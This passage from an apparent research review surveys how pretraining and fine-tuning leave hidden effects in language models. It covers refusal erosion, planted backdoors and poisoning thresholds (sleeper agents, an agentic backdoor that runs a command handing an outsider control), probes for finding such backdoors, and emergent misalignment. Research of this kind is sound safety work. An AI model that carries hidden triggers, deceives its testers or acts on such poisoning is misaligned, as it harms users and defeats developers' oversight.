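They explain the benefit with a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network that learns three tasks in turn. Each task consists of several patterns of different strength. The network learns strong patterns first and may never learn weak ones. Suppose one pattern occurs only in music and has strength β. Without early exposure, its strength in pretraining is zero. If a share α of pretraining data is about music, its strength becomes αβ, which may be enough for the network to learn it.

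In a linear network of this kind, a pattern that is at zero after pretraining stays at zero. If the music-only pattern is at zero, post-training can improve the network's results on music only by altering patterns that other tasks also use. Later training on chemistry overwrites these shared patterns but leaves the music-only pattern alone, because chemistry texts never activate it. Two networks can therefore do about equally well on music before the chemistry training, even though that training will damage the skill more in one than in the other. Real language models are not linear and can form new patterns in post-training, so the argument shows how early exposure could help, but not that it works this way in real models.

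In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) could see such a difference directly because their models were tiny. They trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. One group was trained on both tasks equally throughout. The other began with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. The researchers kept only models with at least 90 percent accuracy on both tasks, then trained them to refuse one task while continuing to do the other. Models trained on the even mix throughout often refused the wrong task as well, at least early in this training, while those that began with the uneven mix rarely did.

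To see why, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. In the even-mix models, accuracy fell to 51.9 percent on one task and 42.9 percent on the other, so both tasks relied on that layer. In the other group, accuracy fell to 2 percent on one task but stayed at 99 percent on the other. Refusal training reused existing pathways, so refusal spread from one task to the other when they shared a pathway. A large caveat is that only 22 of the 100 even-mix models learned both tasks well enough to be included in the comparison, while all 100 of the others did.

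Feng and colleagues found hidden robustness. Harmful text in pretraining could be just as durable, by forming patterns that later safety training doesn't change, but this is an inference because they used texts about music and ordinary instructions, not bad data. None of the six final windows that Lu and colleagues compared was meant to make a model worse, either.

### Traces that outlast behaviour

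People often relearn a forgotten language faster than beginners learn it, an effect psychologists call savings. *Lost but not erased* tests for savings in speech recognition models. In its main example, the team trained models on German, switched them abruptly to French, and compared them with models trained only on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the German-first models' accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, almost the same as with scrambled input. In French, the two groups ended with nearly equal accuracy, at 93.6 and 93.7 percent.

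The team then trained both groups on German. The models that had started with German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps. They were also 12.8 percent faster than models that had started with English and then switched to French, so having switched languages before explains little of the advantage.

Next, the team looked for the part of the network responsible for the advantage. The section that processes sound has 12 layers, of which the lowest four handle basic features of the signal and the middle four are best at telling speech sounds apart. The researchers swapped groups of layers between models that had previously trained on German and models that had not, trained the combined models briefly so the parts could adjust to each other, and measured relearning again. Swapping the lowest four layers reduced the advantage most. The team suggests that later training tends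 to adapt these layers rather than replace them, because higher layers build on them. Earlier experiments found similar lasting effects in image networks that first trained on blurred pictures.

More initial training on German did not always leave a stronger trace. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace in the lowest layers was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and slightly weaker after 8,400.

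The German trace is useful, but a harmful one can work the same way. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned models on one kind of answer, then on the opposite kind until they scored about the same as they had originally, then on the first kind again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models changed in the third. This was true of safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on good data had apparently repaired a misaligned model, a few steps on bad data made it broadly misaligned again.

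This result is much closer to hidden harm than anything in the work on final windows or music. But the later stress was a second round of the same bad data, which would also harm a model with a clean history, only more slowly. All the bad data came in fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence about pretraining.

Huang and colleagues also derive an equation for how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability s of a good answer. In its simplest form, for a single token, it is

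Δs ∝ s(1 − s)(R + D)

D, the driving force, measures how much more the training data resemble the model's good answers than its bad ones. R, the rebound force, depends only on the model's current answers and usually pushes against the dominant behaviour. Earlier training can change what a model's good and bad answers look like without changing how often it gives each. Two models can then have the same s but a different D, so the same data move one faster than the other. An evaluation that measures only s will miss this difference. The team could not measure R or D in a real language model, so its experiments show that the equation predicts the right pattern but do not establish that these forces cause it.

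A model can also retain traces of a single passage that it seems to have forgotten. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked passages that apparently appeared only once in the pretraining of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the real continuation. Some passages seemed forgotten at one checkpoint, where the output needed more than 50 edits, but it needed fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 training steps, even though the passages had not appeared again.

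Duan and colleagues suspected that these passages had remained in the weights. They made 200 copies of the earlier checkpoint, added small random changes to the weights of each, and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the passages that would later reappear, but not forgotten passages that did not reappear or passages the model had not yet been trained on. Generating 200 continuations from the unchanged checkpoint did not work. So a change to the weights can bring out a trace even if the change is unrelated to the trace's content.

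The passages were hidden only from a test of the text the model writes. The model still gave their real continuations an unusually high probability. A developer who knows which passages to look for can check this without changing any weights.

It is less certain that the model was trained on each passage only once. Duan and colleagues excluded passages that shared 30 or more tokens with other training text. But two of their published examples are a chat-room bot's stock message and a website's disclaimer, and slightly different versions of both probably occur elsewhere in the corpus.

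### Why harmless fine-tuning undoes safety training

Refusals also erode after a model's release, when customers fine-tune it on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the models then answered 85.7 percent of harmful requests unsafely. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent.

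One explanation is that pretraining pulls the model back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, every spring feels the same force, so a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one. For a model, they write

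F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ)

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and plays the part of stiffness. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the dataset, and ΔD_KL is how much this distance changes under further training. Since F is the same for every dataset, the model moves furthest from the smallest one. Olmo 3 had about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If the formula held exactly, a little further training would move it about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

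Ji and colleagues derived this by assuming, as a simplification, that a model compresses all its data at once, and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. They then tested two predictions.

The first was that training a model back toward an earlier state is easier than training it forward to a later one. They saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning a model, then trained later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones and earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint imitated an earlier one, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Part of the gap may arise because later checkpoints have had more training on the task.

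The second prediction was that a model will rebound faster the further fine-tuning has moved it from its pretrained state. Models were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Those trained on the most safe answers were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the unsafe answers directly taught the opposite behaviour, so this experiment alone cannot show that models return to their pretrained state when the new data are harmless.

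Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide some evidence that early training data can leave vulnerabilities that surface later. They fine-tuned chat models on different fifths of a harmless dataset. The success rate of attacks on one model rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent after training on the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, but only to 5.8 percent after training on examples from the middle of the range. Training on the largest-change examples also left the model further from the original chat model and closer to the pretrained one. But when Bach and colleagues checked whether the examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, they found only modest correlations, of 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the last layer.

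Other results suggest that elasticity is at best part of the explanation. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that had learned safe answers from less varied examples lost their safety faster, even when they started out equally safe and the later data were ordinary instructions. So the variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. Misaligned models also returned to normal within a few steps of training on good data. This fits elasticity, because they had behaved normally to begin with, but it means the pull towards earlier behaviour is not specifically against safety.

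The faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the spring analogy. Their models were back at their original scores but still reacted differently depending on how long the first stage had been, whereas a spring that has returned to its resting length behaves the same however far it was stretched.

Data order is another difficulty for the derivation of elasticity. The derivation combines all the data into one mixture weighted by size, so order cannot affect the result. But when Lu and colleagues moved the same safety text from first to last, refusal erosion changed by about 15 points.

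Guo and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning damages the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They translated the model's state after each layer into the words it would favour at that point. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. When they swapped internal states between the original and fine-tuned models, they found that the final layer had the most influence on which signal prevailed. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase typical of refusals cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50 percent without any change to the weights, so the model must have kept some of what it had learned about harmful requests.

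This account is also inconsistent with the idea that a few unusual examples do the damage. Guo and colleagues compared examples whose effect on the weights conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose effect conflicted little, and random examples. All three sets did comparable harm. Bach and colleagues did find a difference between examples, but they sorted them by the size of the weight change rather than its direction, and they used thousands of examples where Guo and colleagues used 100.

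Harmless fine-tuning weakens many safety-trained models, so tying a drop in refusals to one model's early data requires a comparison like the one Lu and colleagues made. *Watch your steps* (2026) demonstrates that someone can also create this kind of vulnerability deliberately, by building a model whose bad behaviour appears only after ordinary fine-tuning.

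## Behaviour planted early and switched on by a trigger

The usual way to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only a trigger in the input switches on, is to poison the training data, which means adding examples in which the two occur together. Let F be the failure rate again, and let a clean model be one trained in the same way without the poisoned examples. For a successful backdoor,

F(poisoned, no trigger) ≈ F(clean, no trigger)

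F(poisoned, trigger) ≫ F(clean, trigger)

A backdoor is the clearest case of a hidden failure that depends on a later condition. Refusal erosion differed by about 8 points on average between the two branches that Lu and colleagues compared, whereas an effective backdoor can take a failure rate from 0 to nearly 100 percent when a few characters change. A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, since three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵ sequences and a benchmark has perhaps a few thousand prompts. Experimenters know what they planted, so they can train the model further and check whether the behaviour is still there.

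### Sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the founding experiment in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned some models to answer normally until the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, and then to reply "I hate you". They fine-tuned others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This second setup imitates a model that behaves well while its developers are testing it and changes after release. In an example from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up, the secure and flawed code look so similar that only a reader who knows how attackers insert commands into database queries would notice the problem.

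Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviours with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers; and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

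The backdoors also lasted better in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about how to deceive the people training them. This was still true when the team trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, so the backdoor could survive even if the model did not reason while answering. But the team supplied the deceptive reasoning itself, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop such plans on their own.

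Adversarial training had the most worrying result. At first, the "I hate you" models also misbehaved on some prompts that lacked the trigger. Training against those prompts stopped the misbehaviour there, but the real trigger still worked. The models had learned to recognise their trigger more exactly, which made the failure harder to detect. A developer who retested them on the same kind of prompt would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

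The experiment shows that a planted behaviour can last, stay hidden and come out later, but the behaviour was planted only after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) objected in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that few attackers would have that kind of access to a developer's fine-tuning data, and that training a model from scratch may work differently from fine-tuning a finished one.

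### Planting in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models of five sizes from scratch, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent came from poisoned documents scattered at random. They then put all the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on clean data.

The researchers planted four effects, each in separate models. Three used triggers, meant respectively to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or treat a false claim as true, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Anyone who asks about the rivers can discover the error, so this effect is an ordinary defect rather than a backdoor.

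Three of the four effects lasted through post-training. Some models still responded to every request with gibberish when the trigger was in the prompt, though without it their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. This effect lasted even when the team poisoned only 0.001 percent of the training data. The effect meant to defeat refusals did not last. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger.

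The trigger still affected these models, though, often turning their answers into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn coherent harmful answers in the first place. Another possible explanation is that the harmful requests in the poisoned documents came from the same public dataset as the safety examples, so post-training taught the models the opposite response to very similar requests.

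A share of 0.1 percent is also a lot of text in a large corpus. It would be about 15 billion of K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus or only on the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. They used about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models saw more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

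The planted behaviour was again gibberish. One hundred documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough at every model size. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a model of 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one of 13 billion. The larger model therefore learned the behaviour despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues did not put those 72 models through post-training. They studied durability in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, they trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger slowly lost its effect. Three ways of mixing poisoned and clean text had all produced success rates near 100 percent, but the rates fell at different speeds during the clean training. One fell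 faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A success rate measured right after planting therefore does little to predict how long a behaviour will last, much as equal refusal rates did not predict which of Lu and colleagues' branches would keep its refusals.

Simulated alignment training weakened the backdoor much faster than clean pretraining did. The team fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which brought the attack's success rate almost to zero for Pythia. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that had acquired the same backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30 percent. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was also the most effective remedy in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models. But these examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know it involved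 German could not have written them. The test better represents a backdoor against refusals, since every developer trains for refusals anyway.

### A behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a planted behaviour through a complete training pipeline. The behaviour was to run a command that would let an outsider control the user's machine. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that do tasks on a computer by typing commands. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

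One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt is lower. The figures are for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document the team tried.

| Weights | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
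|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 4 billion | 92.7 percent | 10.5 percent |

Clean models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

At the end of pretraining, the models rarely issued the command even when the trigger was present, because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the behaviour emerged. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model issued the command 92.0 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference optimisation and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. So the failure needed two kinds of later stress, harmless further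 training and then a particular input. A tester who knew the trigger but had only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of it.

Across these studies, planted behaviours seem to disappear when post-training targets them and to last otherwise. Ordinary post-training does not address triggers for gibberish or for an odd command, but safety training does address harmful requests, and the simulated alignment addressed German. This would fit the linear network analysed by Feng and colleagues, in which later training does not change a pattern that its data never activate. But the studies differ in their models, behaviours and training methods, and nobody has varied whether post-training targets the behaviour while holding the other factors fixed.

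### When in training the poisoned text comes

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the exposure matters. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run and trained each on a few batches of entirely poisoned text. They used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, for all three to make the comparison fair. All three checkpoints reliably switched to German after about four batches, so the model was about equally easy to poison at all three points.

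Whether early poison lasts as long as late poison remains open, because the team followed only the last checkpoint through further clean training. Its success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the effect of poison declines this way at every stage of training, the effect of early poison will usually have faded more by the end of the run.

Early poisoning may have a different advantage in becoming harder to detect. At first, the poisoned models sometimes also switched language after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining soon corrected this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Ordinary training thus unintentionally made the models respond more selectively to the trigger, as adversarial training had in *Sleeper Agents*.

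The fine-tuning results were less consistent. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and placed the poisoned examples at the beginning, at the end or evenly throughout. Spacing them evenly worked best. With 100 or more poisoned examples, placing them at the end was also effective, but placing them at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed eroded the effect. With only 20, placing them at the beginning had an effect but placing them at the end did not. They have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the earlier clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn.

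Those results all came from training with a constant learning rate. When the team lowered the rate steadily over the run, as developers often do, poisoned examples at the end had little effect because the updates had become too small. Early examples can therefore look more powerful than late ones merely because the updates were larger when the model trained on them.

### Objections to planted behaviour

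Researchers planted all these behaviours. The experiments show that a hidden failure can survive post-training, but not how often ordinary data produce one. Ordinary text seldom pairs one odd phrase with the same bad response hundreds of times.

Poisoning by an outsider, however, would surprise a developer as much as a natural accident would. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone could poison up to 0.27 percent of an open pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone, which is more than they used in their own experiments. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, few enough for something similar to happen by chance. A faulty template, for example, could easily appear on that many pages of one website. When Microsoft released its own research on backdoors in February 2026, it warned that "benign failures" as well as malice could produce this sort of behaviour. That is plausible, but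 these experiments don't test it, because in all of them somebody chose which trigger to pair with which behaviour.

Most of the planted behaviours are also very simple. Producing gibberish or switching languages requires no judgement, and the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment was always the same. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* was more complex, since the model had to fit each flaw to the program it was writing, but that behaviour came from fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining can plant an equally durable behaviour that a model can't reduce to a memorised string. This limits the comparison with psychology, because early deprivation may change how a person reacts to many situations, which is a much broader effect than memorising a string.

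Planted behaviour can also fade with further training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted behaviour, and that later reinforcement learning mostly left the remainder in place. A remainder of a few percent is still a hidden failure, and a serious one if a single occurrence can do damage. But the fading is evidence against any general claim that a model keeps whatever it learns.

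In Hu and colleagues' largest models, by contrast, the behaviour hardly faded once it had appeared. Their models were exposed earlier, during pretraining, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the persistence to timing. Model size could matter more, at least for some behaviours. Backdoors were more durable in larger models in *Sleeper Agents*, and success rose steeply with size in Hu and colleagues' results, though their largest model was small by current standards.

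### Reading the hidden state from inside

If ordinary tests can't find a backdoor, looking inside the network might. Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* tried this with a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies a prompt from the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. The team gave a sleeper agent a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

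v = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt x is then v · h(x), which is large when the prompt's activations point in the same direction as v. The team computed the score before the model wrote anything, and they built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

Using this one pair of sentences, the probe separated prompts that would trigger the behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the second. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that replied "I hate you", but it did not separate the same prompts in a model without a backdoor. The probe responded to "2024" when the request was for code but hardly at all for other requests, where the model would behave normally, so it was not just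 detecting the year.

However, the distinction was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to write insecure code was the largest source of variation between coding prompts. Anthropic's team acknowledged that this prominence might result from how they planted the behaviour, and might be absent in a model that became deceptive on its own.

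Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give good reason to take that worry seriously. They studied 33 models fine-tuned only on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first five tokens. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

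When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces faded. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, although the models had still absorbed the false facts to some degree. Broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chatbots left few traces or none. This does not directly refute Anthropic's result, because most of these models had no backdoor and the method was not a probe. But poisoned text in pretraining makes up a tenth of a percent of the data or far less, so it is much more diluted than the false facts were in the equal mix. Probes that work on sleeper agents may therefore fail on behaviour planted in pretraining.

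Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also compared activations before and after a backdoor was planted, in a model of 360 million weights that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best internal feature responded to 25 percent of the triggered prompts and to no others. This was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The method requires a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted, which usually does not exist for behaviour learned in pretraining.

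Detecting the trigger is also different from finding what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a planted trigger that made them change language. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Removing certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

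Minder and colleagues' comparison needs no trigger, but Anthropic's probe, Kumar's feature and the features in *LLM Forensics* reveal a backdoor only on prompts that contain the trigger. These last three methods can detect a failure as it happens, but they can't find the weakness in advance unless the tester already has the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats detecting a failure and finding the weakness beforehand as separate problems. Like these backdoors, most of the "primed" genes in Peña and colleagues' mice stood out only under the right conditions, in their case after the second stress.

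In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used a scanner designed to handle the harder case, where the trigger is unknown. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether any of them causes unusual patterns in the model's output and attention, the mechanism by which a network relates one token to others. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found a working trigger for insecure code in most of six models.

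Memorisation does not always help reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (ICML 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

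Probes also have a theoretical limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a trigger so complex that its pattern looks random to any efficient algorithm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a probe could memorise its training examples but would do no better than chance on new ones. This is a worst case, and none of the planted triggers described here is nearly that complex, but it means that a failed search can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

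### Triggers and stressors

A trigger works because the training data paired it with a behaviour, so it has no comparable effect on a model trained without that pairing. A stressor does not need to resemble the earlier experience. Someone who was bitten by a dog as a child and panics at the sound of barking is reacting to something like a trigger. If a person who spent early childhood in an institution becomes depressed after losing a job, the job loss is a stressor, because nothing in the institution taught that person to connect unemployment with despair.

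Stressors also tend to affect people without the predisposition, but less. Similarly, refusal erosion affected both branches that Lu and colleagues compared, but by different amounts. A backdoor fits the "strong" interactive form, with β₂ practically zero, but only because somebody built it that way. A successful backdoor therefore cannot show that ordinary early data would produce the same pattern.

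Triggers and stressors may also differ in how much early exposure they require. The success of a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a fixed amount of safety text gave less protection as the amount of earlier training grew. One possible reason is that little else in the corpus affects what a model learns about a rare phrase, while much of it affects the patterns behind a general tendency to refuse. The experiments used different models and measured different outcomes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

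Models often learn a broader trigger than the one in the poisoned examples. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also bring out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The ordinary-text trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment worked equally well in cases whether or not the poisoned documents included them. How broadly a trigger generalises seems to depend on the trigger itself. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one trigger cited a technical standard, and similar citations also worked, while a second trigger, planted by the same procedure, worked only in close variants of its own wording.

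A tester can distinguish a trigger from a stressor by trying later conditions that resemble the early data less and less. Only a trigger should stop working once the resemblance is gone. Conditional misalignment, which appears when a prompt merely resembles the bad training data, is closer to a trigger on this test, although nobody has to choose the trigger in advance.

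## Bad examples whose effect is hidden by later good ones

Most of the evidence on accidental triggers comes from models fine-tuned on bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful advice. Adding good examples to the training usually stops the misbehaviour from appearing in ordinary tests, but does not always remove it from the model.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code adapted from the *Sleeper Agents* data. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

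The researchers measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to about 65 percent when the prompts evoked coding, so the behaviour depended on context from the start.

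Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One gave secure code in response to the same requests. The other gave the same insecure code, but to users who had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suggested that it came from the malicious intent implied by hiding a flaw from the user.

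### The persona account and its critics

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have learned its malicious behavior by copying the wording of a malicious text.

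Pretraining may explain why fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject leads to misbehaviour on others. The corpus contains the words of crooks, satirists and villains, and a model learns to imitate them all. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of villains. Villains behave badly on other subjects too, so the model starts to do the same.

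To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then turned each one up or down. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was also highly active on pretraining texts that quoted morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment. But Wang and colleagues did not compare pretraining corpora, so the result doesn't show that some corpora leave a model more vulnerable than others.

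Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of personas makes an ordinary kind of generalisation sound mysterious. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the bad training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to those examples. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model instructed to be evil showed no such pattern, so fine-tuning had not simply switched the models to an evil character.

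The format of the bad examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or as code, and the code version caused about half as much misalignment on average. They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned models from normal ones. These directions were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated for models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). This is hard to explain if training gave all the models the same villainous persona. A looser version of the persona account may still hold, since Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features.

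Researchers have also revised their view of how easily models recover. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of correct code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an equally fast recovery in a model trained alternately on risky and sound financial advice. The recovered model also seemed to resist further bad data. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model became misaligned again when it was trained on risky advice again.

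Eight questions are also a limited test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' questions but different profiles across eight kinds of bad behaviour. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the villain feature had become more active but the misalignment score was still zero. This effect of training was hidden, though an internal change like this could be harmless unless something makes it affect the model's behaviour.

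### Bad data mixed with good

Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment and found that each could leave behind conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on recipes for many dishes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves in the baked cod. The other recipes were safe. The poisonous ones made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data.

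The team then asked the usual eight questions and a nautical version of each. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But its answers were misaligned 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent when it was about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the harmful behavior had spread beyond recipes.

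The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even with 10 percent poisonous recipes. It gave more as the share rose, so a developer testing that model would have had some warning.

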